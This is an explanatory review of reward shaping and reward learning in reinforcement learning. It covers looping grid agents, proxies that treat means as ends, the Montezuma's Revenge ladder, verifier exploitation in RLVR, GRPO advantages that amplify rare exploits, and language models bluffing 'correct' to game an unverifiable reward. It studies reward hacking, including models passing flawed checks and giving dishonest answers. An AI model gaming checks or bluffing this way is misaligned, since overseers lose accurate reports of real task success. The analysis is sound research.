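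A designer can add dense rewards to a sparse reward without changing the ranking of policies, but equally frequent rewards can also make it optimal to move in circles. The density of a reward therefore does not determine whether the optimal policy exploits it. When an agent is rewarded for approaching a goal, it matters more whether it loses the same amount when it moves away.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this on two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In both, an agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid to reach a goal in the opposite corner. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with a single gap lay across the grid. In LavaCrossing, the barrier was a line of lava with a single gap, and stepping into the lava ended the run with a reward of 0. Reaching the goal earned a reward of up to 1, with a deduction for the time taken. The agent had no memory and saw only the squares near it.

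The researchers tested two shaping rewards based on straight-line distance to the goal. One was potential-based. The other, like the bicycle reward, rewarded the agent for getting closer but did not penalise it for moving away. In 20 training runs with the bicycle-like reward, ten on each task, no agent learned to reach the goal. In almost every test after training, they went round in loops. An agent that ran out of time had collected 11.0 to 11.5 in shaping rewards, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 under the potential-based reward. Agents trained with the potential-based reward reached average success rates of 97 percent on SimpleCrossing and 61 percent on LavaCrossing by the end of training.

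Both rewards were dense and used the same distances, so density cannot explain the difference. The result also fits the calculation for A and B. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and can have a discounted return of up to about 2.0, similar to the return for reaching the goal.

Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistakes in the original reward. In the block-stacking task, for example, a designer could add a potential that rises as the gripper approaches the red block. Flipping the block over would earn as much as it did before, and the agent might learn this behavior sooner.

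### Constant rewards and the end of a run

Designers often add the same small number to every step, either as a bonus for staying alive or as a penalty for taking time. If a run lasts T steps, adding c to each step adds

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

to the return. When runs never end, this is the same for every policy and makes no difference. When the agent can affect how long a run lasts, a bonus favours longer runs and a penalty favours shorter ones.

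Suppose an agent receives a bonus c at every step and is one step from a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.99. It earns 1 + c if it finishes and a discounted total of 100c if it never does, so a bonus of just over 0.01 is enough to make it avoid the goal forever. This can happen even without a reward for moving closer or a loop to exploit, because the agent only has to delay.

A penalty on each step can make failing early more rewarding than reaching the goal. Suppose a goal with a reward of 1 is ten steps away, a cliff is one step away, and falling off ends the run with no further penalty. With γ = 0.9 and no step penalty, walking to the goal has a return of about 0.39 and falling has a return of 0. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the returns are about −0.26 for walking to the goal and −0.1 for falling, so the agent would do best to jump. In Sutton and Barto's maze, a penalty of −1 per step makes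 the robot escape faster because escaping is the only way to end the run.

A potential-based reward would remove this incentive to end the episode early. If terminal states have a potential of 0 and all other states have a potential of 1, then with γ = 0.9 each ordinary step carries a penalty of 0.1 and the last step carries a penalty of 1. This last penalty equals the discounted total of the step penalties the agent would receive if it continued forever, so stopping early doesn't reduce its total discounted penalty.

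However, this penalty also no longer encourages the agent to hurry. Favoring a faster escape from the maze requires changing the ranking of policies, which potential-based shaping cannot do. The designer has to include the time penalty in the task reward and check every way a run can end.

### The same best policy can be harder to learn

Potential-based shaping can greatly change how an agent learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains this for Q-learning, an algorithm that updates a table of estimated Q-values after every step. He compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s. If the two agents have the same experiences, they make the same updates. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in the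 state, so the usual rules for choosing actions work the same way for both agents.

In effect, the potential is a first guess at how good each state is. Further experience can correct the guess, which helps explain why shaping does not change the optimal policy. The best guess would be the true value of each state under the optimal policy, because the agent could then choose the best action from its next expected reward alone. But a poor guess can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results that when the initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, estimates that are too high avoid this problem, because the agent keeps trying actions that have not yet turned out worse than estimated.

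Khabibullaev and Dandekar found a case where a potential misled agents badly at first. They set the potential to −1 at the starting square, rising towards 0 near the goal, and to 0 in terminal states, as the theorem requires. Lava is also a terminal state, so stepping into it from halfway to the goal, where the potential is −0.5, earns a shaping reward of 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. The best ordinary step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

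Over a whole run, an agent earns the same discounted total of shaping rewards, 1, whether it dies in lava or reaches the goal. Only reaching the goal also earns the task reward, so stepping into lava is never the best policy. But an agent that dies gets the rest of its shaping reward immediately, while one that keeps walking gets it in small amounts and has to find the goal. In Wiewiora's terms, the potential is a guess that every ordinary state is worse than the end of the run, however the run ends.

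The researchers compared the straight-line potential with one based on the shortest path around the lava, testing each with views of 7 × 7 and 5 × 5 squares. The table gives the results on LavaCrossing, averaged over ten training runs. Early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps of training.

| Reward | Early deaths, 7 × 7 | Early deaths, 5 × 5 | Final success, 7 × 7 | Final success, 5 × 5 |
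|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 22.5% | 18.7% | 76% | 71% |
| With straight-line potential | 53.3% | 58.2% | 61% | 71% |
| With shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 43.0% | 93% | 89% |

Both potentials were associated with more early deaths, but the shortest-path potential still improved learning overall. With the goal reward alone, agents mostly failed because they could not find the gap. They rarely died after early training, and in 88 percent of the runs that timed out, they had not crossed the lava line. The shortest-path potential led agents through the gap, while the straight-line potential often led them towards the lava. The tasks were small, and the researchers treated the comparison of death rates as exploratory, though they had predicted the increase in early deaths from the mathematics.

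They also tried lowering the potential of squares next to lava to keep agents away. In this version, 56.3 percent of the early runs ended in lava, slightly more than with the straight-line potential alone. The reward for stepping from a square into lava is −Φ(s), so lowering that square's potential makes the step into lava more rewarding. The gap is also next to the lava, so lowering its potential makes it less attractive.

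Adding 1 to the potential of every ordinary state, while keeping terminal states at 0, should remove the immediate reward for dying. The shaping reward for stepping into lava would fall from 0.5 to −0.5, while the reward for a good ordinary step would fall only from about 0.12 to 0.11. The best policy would stay the same. However, the change would also make the last step to the goal less rewarding, and the researchers did not test it on LavaCrossing.

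They did test it on SimpleCrossing, while trying to explain a different failure. With the 5 × 5 view and the shortest-path potential, three of ten training runs produced agents that went in loops and never learned. A negative potential gives the agent a small positive reward for standing still, up to about 0.01 a step when it is no further from the goal than at the start. These rewards don't change how policies compare on discounted return, but their undiscounted sum grows with the length of the episode. In the three failed training runs, agents that ran out of time collected a total of 2.51 to 2.77, while agents that reached the goal collected 2.11 to 2.14. This looked like the incentive to stall that a constant bonus creates.

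Adding 1 to the potential turned the reward for standing still into a penalty, but two of ten training runs still failed, while none failed with the goal reward alone. The incentive to stall therefore does not fully explain the failures. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that agents with a small view may be unable to estimate values that depend on their position in the whole grid, or that the training software's rescaling of rewards may have interfered.

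The failures are consistent with the theorem, which still applies when the agent cannot see the whole grid, because the potentials cancel along every path it could take. Under the theorem, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but an agent stuck in a loop never learns that policy. Evaluating such an agent could therefore appear to show reward hacking. If the agent is a real robot, deaths during training can also matter, regardless of the policy it finally learns.

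### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write shaping rewards from a description of a task, but these rewards usually do not have the potential-based form. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to write reward functions for nine grid tasks and four simulated robot tasks. The functions added bonuses for progress and subgoals without the corrections that would make the bonuses cancel out, so the researchers note that the functions are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

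On DoorKey, a task in which an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, one of these functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5 percent of the time. With the researchers' discount factor (γ) of 0.99, walking forward forever would have a return of 2, which is more than the reward for success. The researchers call this *reward flooding* because frequent small rewards outweigh the reward for completing the task.

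The reward functions could depend on what had already happened in a run, so a function could reward picking up the key only once. This stops the agent from dropping the key and picking it up again for more reward. The one-time reward still changes the task, because the agent keeps it at the end of the run. If the door were already open, the agent might make a detour for a key it did not need. With a potential-based reward for holding the key, the bonus would be subtracted again by the end of the run.

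Shaping without a guarantee still helped considerably on some tasks. The table gives average success rates over ten training runs. One column covers rewards that the model wrote in a single attempt, and another covers rewards that it revised using the results of short trials.

| Task | Task reward only | Model's first attempt | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
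| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The gains were largest on DoorKey and KeyCorridor, where agents seldom succeeded with the sparse task reward. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents already succeeded more often with the task reward alone, and every shaped reward in the table did worse on average. Shaping did not help on every hard task, since on two harder ones no reward produced a success rate of even 1 percent. Reward hacking may not explain all the lower scores, because in some reward functions the codes for different actions were mixed up, and in a few the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

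On DoorKey, success depended mainly on which reward function the model happened to write. The researchers trained five agents on each of five functions it wrote. Differences between the functions accounted for an estimated 96 percent of the variation in success (confidence interval 66 to 100 percent). All five functions came from the same model for the same task, so a sensible task description was not enough to ensure a good reward function.

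Better instructions made some of the failures less common. When Wang and colleagues described all the available actions to the model and warned it about common mistakes, its first attempts on DoorKey led to an average success rate of 79.2 percent. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, reached 91.1 percent with the same instructions. Revision raised these averages to 94.6 and 99.9 percent, but neither improvement was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

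An automatic check looked for faulty rewards by comparing the shaped reward with the agent's success at the actual task. It warned the model about possible reward hacking if the average shaped reward in a trial was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20 percent. The check could catch an agent walking in circles for bonuses, but it also gave false alarms when an agent was making real progress and had not yet learned to finish the task. In a small test on KeyCorridor, with three training runs for each version, removing this check raised the success rate from 71 to 100 percent.

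The check failed completely on two tasks where a simulated robot had to run or hop forward. These tasks had no definition of success, so the software always recorded a success rate of zero. Every robot that earned a high reward therefore triggered the warning, and the language model then removed shaping rewards that had been helping the robot move.

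## Treating means as ends

A designer who adds a reward for an intermediate step usually believes that the step leads to the goal. Rewarding an agent for picking up a key, for example, makes sense only if the key opens a door that matters. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study what happens when a proxy reward reflects such beliefs, so that the agent earns reward in states the designer values only because good outcomes tend to follow them.

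They distinguish a state's *reward*, which is what being there is worth in itself, from its *value*, which also counts what comes later. Their agents run forever without discounting, so they judge a policy by its average reward per step. If r\* is the best average that any policy can achieve, the value of a state s is

V\*(s) = lim E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ) − r\*)] as γ approaches 1

for an agent that starts in s and follows the best policy. This is how much the agent can expect to collect from s over and above its long-run average.

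A proxy r̂ *conflates* reward and value if there are constants c > 0 and k such that, for every state,

c·r̂(s) + k = (1 − β)·r(s) + β·V\*(s)

The *degree of conflation*, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. At β = 1, the proxy is the value function itself. The constants c and k are there because rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount in every state, doesn't change which policy has the highest average reward.

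### A small bonus at the middle state

Their main example has three states. In the *common state* the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches the *instrumental goal*, which I will call the middle state, where the reward is −1. There it can stay or move on to the *terminal goal*, where the reward is a large number M. From the terminal goal it always returns to the common state.

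If ε is 0.01 and M is 20, a round trip takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state, one in the middle state and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, and no policy does better. The worst policy goes to the middle state and stays there, earning an average of −1 per step.

Now suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except at the middle state, where it gives b instead of −1. Round trips earn (20 + b)/102 per step and staying in the middle state earns b, so staying is better whenever b is above 20/101, or about 0.198. A proxy that gives 20 at the goal and 0.2 at the middle state therefore makes staying optimal, even though it is the worst possible policy under the true reward. If we apply the polytope picture to long-run state frequencies, the angle between this proxy and the true reward is only about 3 degrees.

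A proxy that gave 0 at the middle state would also be wrong, since it omits the penalty for being there, but the agent would still make round trips. In this example the sparser proxy is safer, which fits Sutton and Barto's advice against rewarding subgoals.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of conflation, optimising the proxy gives a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough (Theorem 1). Their proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², which for β = 0.05 means ε below about 0.017 and M above 3,600. These bounds are loose, since M = 26 is enough for the same β when ε = 0.01.

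Under the theorem, any degree of conflation is harmful in some environment, but which environment can depend on the degree. In any one version of the example, a slight enough degree does no harm. With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, the agent keeps making round trips until β reaches about 0.06. With ε = 1/15, it does so until β reaches about 0.13.

The paper's example of a small bonus is a proxy reward of M/20 at the middle state, which changes the agent's behaviour only when ε is below 1/19. The paper's diagram uses ε = 1/15 and M = 20. At those values the bonus must exceed 1.25 to change the agent's behaviour, but M/20 is only 1. The paper claims the effect only for small ε and large M, so this isn't an error, but it shows how strongly the effect depends on how rarely the agent can reach the goal.

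### Which environments are vulnerable

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of the example that create the danger. One is that the agent cannot often visit some high-reward states. If the agent could always leave the common state on the first attempt, a round trip would take three steps, and the bonus at the middle state would have to exceed 10 to make the agent stay.

The other property is that some high-value states are easy to visit repeatedly but have a true reward well below average. If the agent had to leave the middle state after one step, no bonus there could do this kind of harm, because every visit would lead to the goal.

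They suggest how this might happen outside toy problems, using a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists treat the disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, first for a minute or so and later for longer. A reward learned from transcripts of professional therapy might credit each short abstention. The rewards stop when a cured patient leaves, so the AI therapist could earn more by having the patient repeat short abstentions indefinitely. Similarly, an agent whose goal was to be shut down might earn reward for steps towards shutdown and stay on to collect more.

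Nobody has shown that a real system behaves this way for this reason. Marklund and colleagues say Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example and leave a general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a flawed proxy is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### Learning value from comparisons

A designer can make this mistake by hand, but Marklund and colleagues are more concerned with rewards learned from people's choices. In the usual method, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The algorithm assumes that the person prefers the first clip with probability

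σ(score of first clip − score of second clip), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and that a clip's score is its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. It then looks for the reward function that best predicts the choices.

The trouble is that people also care about what will happen after the clip ends. Someone who judges two clips of a chess game will look at the final positions, even if winning is all that matters to them and neither clip shows a win. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which adds to the partial return the value that they assign to the final state:

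r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

Suppose a person who chooses this way sees two one-step clips that start in the common state. One ends in the middle state and the other ends back in the common state. Because the clips start in the same state, the person is comparing the values of the two final states. But the algorithm has no term for value, so it treats the choice as a comparison of those states' rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of this kind that together connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant (Theorem 2), which is conflation of degree 1.

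With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, the learned rewards for the three states would be about 0, 18.6 and 19.8. The middle state's reward is almost as high as the goal's because the goal is only one step away, and an agent trained on these rewards will stay in the middle state. This happens whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is 1.01 for this ε (Theorem 3). The goal is worth reaching only if M is above 1, so this covers almost every case in which the agent should go there.

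These theorems cover only one-step clips. In a longer clip, the true rewards count at every step and the value counts only at the end, so the learned reward should be some mixture of the two. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment with longer clips too, but whether the mixture contains enough value to pass the threshold would depend on the clips and the environment.

### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

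The best-known possible case comes from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine video games without giving the agents the score. Instead, a neural network learned a reward from up to 6,800 comparisons per game between clips of 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds). The researchers normally kept collecting comparisons and updating this reward model while the agent trained. In a separate experiment, they trained a new agent from scratch on a finished reward model that they no longer updated. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learned reward then rose while the game score fell sharply.

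In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues report that the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. This case has both of the dangerous properties, since the agent can stand on the rung for any length of time but cannot keep collecting the key. In Private Eye, the agent paced back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues think this was a different problem, because the learned reward seems to have given credit for nearly catching the suspect.

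It is doubtful that the ladder is a result of learning from human choices, although *Reward Learning*, Van Roy's (2025) lecture notes, presents it as one. Most of the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues used a program that chose whichever clip had the higher game score, regardless of what the clip might lead to. The frozen reward models were probably trained on this program's choices too, because they came from the best of several training runs, and the researchers had only one run per game with human labels.

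The reward model could also learn to reward the top rung because each label applies to a whole clip. A clip in which the agent gets the key also shows the moments just before, so the model may give some of the credit to the ladder. Ibarz and colleagues report that their learned rewards were less accurate over short intervals, and that agents could exploit badly timed rewards in some games. If this is what happened, a learned reward can treat a means as an end even when the labels don't reflect human beliefs about the future.

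The runs with human labels give better evidence that people's beliefs get into the reward. Ibarz and colleagues told the contractors who labelled the clips to judge only the outcome visible in each one, but in Pong and Breakout the contractors favoured hitting the ball over scoring points. This sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball, because it could get an easy hit when play restarted. Labellers also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This produced what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating something useless. Human reward shaping probably helped in Beamrider, though, where agents did better with human labels than with the program's labels.

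Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. With continued feedback, a labeller could mark down an exploit as soon as the agent began to use it often. This is a practical remedy when an agent keeps collecting reward for an intermediate step instead of pursuing the goal, but it depends on the labeller recognising that the agent has stopped making progress.

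### Advantage in place of value

People may also judge clips by how good the decisions in them were. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between its value and the value of the best action available in the same state:

A\*(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s)

The optimal advantage function is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) suppose that people score a clip by adding up its advantages. An algorithm that assumes people add up rewards instead would learn the advantage function and treat it as a reward.

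This is a much safer mistake. If the highest reward in every state is exactly 0, no policy can have a return above 0, and an agent gets 0 by always taking the best action, so the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward. As Knox and colleagues point out, this is the reward that potential-based shaping gives when the potential is V\*. The agent still earns the true reward, but it gets nothing extra for staying in a high-value state.

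The table shows the difference in the three-state example. It gives the average reward per step for three policies when ε = 0.01 and M = 20, with the value of the common state set to 0. Changes in value cancel out over time, so each average in the advantage row is the true average minus r\* (about 0.19).

| Reward | Wait in the common state | Make round trips | Stay in the middle state |
|---|---|---|---|
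| True reward | 0 | 0.19 | −1 |
| True reward, except 0.3 at the middle state | 0 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| Value | 0 | 0.38 | 18.6 |
| Advantage | −0.19 | 0 | −1.19 |

An algorithm learns only an approximation of the advantage, so the highest learned value in a state may not be 0. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and an agent is two steps from a goal that ends the run. A step forward has an advantage of 0 and a step back has an advantage of −2. If the learned values are all 1.1 too high, a step forward earns 1.1 and a step back earns −0.9. The agent gains 0.2 each time it goes forward and back again, so it does best by never finishing. Comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal this error, because the error adds the same amount to both scores.

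Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, with 1,080 learned advantage functions. For each function, they compared an agent that used it as a reward with an agent that took the action with the highest learned advantage. Performance differed in only 75 cases. In 73 of those, they could predict the better agent from whether the total learned advantage around the best loop in the grid was positive or negative. A positive total makes the agent that uses the function as a reward avoid ending the run, and a negative total makes it seek an ending, regardless of which the task requires.

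Including clips that continue after the run has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, can reduce the error by giving the algorithm a fixed reference point. This brought the highest learned numbers closer to 0, though not all the way. Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking advantage for reward is "not ruinous" on average, and the learned advantage helped agents learn faster than the true reward did. But they warn against relying on advantage as a reward, because it often introduces an arbitrary bias for or against ending a run.

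Knox and colleagues also use the advantage to make sense of the usual way of training chatbots. Developers typically treat each reply as a separate task and train the model to give the highest-scoring reply, which seems to ignore the rest of the conversation. If the scores are really advantages, this is the right way to use them, because an advantage already accounts for what follows. Knox and colleagues still consider the bias about ending a run particularly important, because learning from human feedback was the main safeguard for language models when they wrote.

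Whether an algorithm learns a value or an advantage can depend on the form of reward it can learn. When each action has only one possible outcome, the sum of a clip's advantages equals its bootstrapped return minus the value of its first state. Two clips that start in the same state have the same value subtracted, so people would make the same choices whether they judged by advantages or by bootstrapped return. An algorithm limited to rewards on states can fit one-step choices only by giving high rewards to promising states. One that can reward actions could fit them with the advantage instead, although these comparisons alone would not rule out adding the same amount to the reward of every action in a state. State rewards work better when the environment changes, as Fu and colleagues found for rewards learned from demonstrations, but here they add the risk of rewarding a state for what it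 leads to.

### Separating goals from beliefs

To fix this, Marklund and Van Roy have the algorithm learn two functions from the choices, a reward r for each step and a value V for the final state of a clip. V can then account for the person's hopes for the future, and the agent trains only on r.

Comparisons can separate V from r because V counts once per clip and r counts at every step. Suppose two clips of equal length both end in the middle state, but the agent arrives at the last moment in the first clip and arrives early and waits in the second. The values cancel, and the person prefers the first clip because it contains fewer steps at −1. This preference reveals that being in the middle state is worse than being in the common state, which one-step comparisons could not show.

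Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function captures the person's preferences over complete futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, and that in each imagined future the clip's effects eventually wear off. If both hold, then in any pair of r and V that fits all the person's preferences between clips, r ranks complete futures correctly, even if the person imagines the wrong futures (their Alignment Theorem).

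They tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the other, and so thought that every corner was close to the goal. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, those comparisons would take about 20 hours. Learning was slower when the values were large compared with the rewards, and faster when both clips ended in the same state.

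The simulated people chose according to the bootstrapped return, so the test shows only that the method works if real people choose that way. Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what would happen under other assumptions. The table shows whether the learned reward matches the person's goals, given unlimited data and an agent that knows how the environment works.

| How the person scores clips | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes advantage | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
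|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The bootstrapped model does at least as well as the others in every row, but it fails when people judge decisions by advantage and are wrong about the environment. A person who thinks leaving the grid on the left is a shortcut to a treasure on the right approves of moving left at the left edge. All three algorithms then learn a reward for that move, and the agent pushes against the wall.

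A simpler option is to have people compare complete runs, so that they don't have to anticipate what happens next. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do this in their work on repairing proxies, to reduce errors from a wrong model of how people choose. But complete runs take longer to judge, and tasks that never end have no complete runs to compare.

The bootstrapped model also assumes that the person's reward depends on a state the algorithm can observe. Van Roy notes that people may keep track of a situation in their own way, in which case the algorithm has to infer both their states and what those states are worth. Marklund and colleagues doubt that an algorithm can separate means from ends perfectly even with a better model. In an environment like their example, a little remaining confusion between the two could be enough to keep the agent in the middle state.

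## Why sparse rewards are still exploited

In their June 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues state the case for sparse rewards very briefly. Each term that a designer adds to a reward gives the policy another surface to exploit, so sparse rewards are harder to hack because "they offer fewer degrees of freedom". The argument needs four premises:

1. An agent can exploit a reward only where the reward is wrong.
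2. Each part of a reward is one more thing that can be wrong.
3. A sparse reward has fewer parts than a dense one.
4. A reward with fewer mistakes leads to less hacking.

That exploits need a mistake is true almost by definition. The other premises have exceptions.

Some added reward terms create no new exploits. Potential-based shaping, for example, adds a term to every step without changing the ranking of policies. Other terms remove exploits, such as a penalty that stops a cleaning robot from tipping out its dustbin.

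It is also unclear whether sparse rewards have fewer parts than dense ones. Yang and colleagues count a learned reward model's score for a finished answer as a sparse reward because the model being trained receives it only at the end. But the neural network that produces this score can have billions of parameters. Similarly, a suite of 200 software tests gives a single reward, but any of the tests might be wrong.

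Having fewer mistakes in a reward doesn't necessarily reduce hacking, because one mistake can matter more than several. Suppose a task has ten stages, and each check a designer writes independently has a 5 percent chance of being exploitable. If the designer checks every stage, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one check is exploitable, compared with 5 percent for a single check at the end. But if each stage earns a tenth of the total reward, an agent that exploits one stage avoids only a tenth of the work, while an agent that exploits the final check avoids all of it. On average, 5 percent of the reward is open to exploitation in both designs.

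This calculation assumes that the agent can collect each stage reward only once. If it can collect one repeatedly, as in the circling bicycle example, the single check is safer. The calculation also assumes that the final check is no harder to get right than a check on one stage, which is doubtful for something like a large program.

### One check at the end

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks that a program can grade, usually by checking the final answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tested a check that sometimes accepted wrong answers and did not change during training. The model's average reward rose while its share of correct answers fell, because training made the model more likely to give wrong answers that passed the check. A correction based on audits reversed the trend.

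A better grader reduces exploitation but may not eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers also trained models with a larger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, in place of GPT-4o-mini. The models exploited the larger grader less, but the panel of stronger judges still rejected some of the newly credited criteria throughout training.

Even an accurate check of the result does not distinguish between ways of reaching it. Yang and colleagues concede that this can leave a model "right for the wrong reasons", but they also see an advantage in leaving the method open. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, found its famous Move 37 because its reward did not prescribe how to play. Any legal way of winning is acceptable in Go, but a program that passes software tests by looking up stored answers has not solved the problem.

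### When the exploit is the only success

Training can reinforce only what the agent tries. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 solves a problem honestly, one in 500 exploits a flaw in the check, and both earn a reward of 1. About 95 percent of the rewarded attempts would be exploits. If half of all attempts were honest successes, the same exploit would make up only about 0.4 percent of the rewarded attempts.

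Training can favour an exploit over an honest solution even when both earn the same reward. In the simplest model of learning, the agent has one adjustable number for each behaviour, and each update is proportional to how often the agent tries that behaviour. If two behaviours earn the same reward, training therefore reinforces the more common one faster, so the agent can end up with the exploit if it rarely tries the honest solution.

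The effect is easy to calculate for *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common way to train language models. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the algorithm scores each one against the others. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the score as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i, r̄ is the group's mean reward and s is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive score more likely and answers with a negative score less likely. This score is also called an advantage, although it compares an answer with the rest of its group and not with the best possible action.

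Suppose the group has 16 answers, and 15 of them fail while one passes by an exploit. The mean is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the exploit has an advantage of 0.9375/0.242, or 3.87. If 8 of the 16 pass, each has an advantage of only 1. No answer in a group of this size can have a larger advantage than a lone success. (*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) gives a slightly lower maximum, which comes to 3.75 here, because it uses the sample standard deviation, with a divisor of 15 instead of 16.)

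If all 16 answers fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. On a problem the model cannot solve honestly, the groups that contain an exploit may be the only ones that change its behaviour.

The table adds two cases with partial credit for honest attempts. Its last column leaves out the division by s, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does.

| Rewards in the group of 16 | Advantage of an answer that earns 1 | Without dividing by s |
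|---|---|---|
| One exploit at 1, fifteen failures at 0 | 3.87 | 0.94 |
| Eight successes at 1, eight failures at 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One exploit at 1, seven honest attempts at 0.2, eight at 0.8 | 1.44 | 0.45 |
| One exploit at 1, fifteen honest attempts at 0.8 | 3.87 | 0.19 |

With mixed partial credit, the exploit's advantage falls to 1.44, and the eight better attempts each get an advantage of 0.80, so the model also learns to write more answers like them. But when all 15 honest attempts earn a reward of 0.8, the exploit's advantage returns to 3.87, even though the honest attempts earn more on average. This happens because dividing by s measures the exploit's lead relative to the group's spread, which here comes entirely from the exploit. Partial credit therefore reduces the exploit's advantage only if it gives honest attempts different rewards. Without the division, raising their mean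 reward would be enough to reduce it.

The division also magnifies small bonuses. If all 16 answers fail but one earns an extra 0.01 for neat formatting, that answer has an advantage of 3.87. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) finds that, in agents that rarely succeed, the division alone can determine whether an added dense reward is harmless or catastrophic.

Pass-or-fail rewards look better once the model is good at the task. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) points out that the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero as correct answers become common. If 15 of 16 answers pass, each pass has an advantage of about 0.26. If all 16 pass and one of them is an exploit, every advantage is 0, so training does not reinforce the exploit. With a graded reward, an exploit that earned 1 while the 15 honest answers earned 0.9 would have an advantage of 3.87. Under a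 pass-or-fail reward, an exploit cannot score higher than an honest success, which already earns the maximum.

### A race between bluffing and learning

Honest success can become more common during training, so an exploit that earns the most reward at the start may not be the behavior the model ends up with. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this in *Honesty Is a Race*, using language models that had to say whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, and a program could then confirm the failure. It could also answer "correct", which no test can confirm.

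The model received a reward of b for answering "correct" and r for answering "buggy" with a valid input. Answering "correct" on a buggy function is a bluff that always receives b. An honest attempt receives r with probability p, the model's success rate at finding valid inputs, so bluffing has the higher expected reward when pr is less than b. One of the models started with p = 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b for an honest attempt to match the expected reward of bluffing.

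Most of the tests used a logic task with the same structure. On this task, one reward went to honest answers that a checker accepted. The other was a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both had the same expected reward at the start, but only the checker's reward increased as the model improved. In nine matched pairs of runs where bluffing earned more reward at first, all the lottery runs collapsed into bluffing. With the checker, five of the nine runs ended at least 60 percent honest, and two more ended between 20 and 60 percent.

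The successful runs often came close to failing. When pr was 95 percent of b, four runs with the checker fell to between 6 and 48 percent honest before recovering to between 68 and 85 percent. The model was getting better at honest answers, which raised p before bluffs had replaced them. A simple classifier fitted to the original model's internal activations could still separate the two kinds of problem in the collapsed models, so these models had kept the ability to tell the answers apart.

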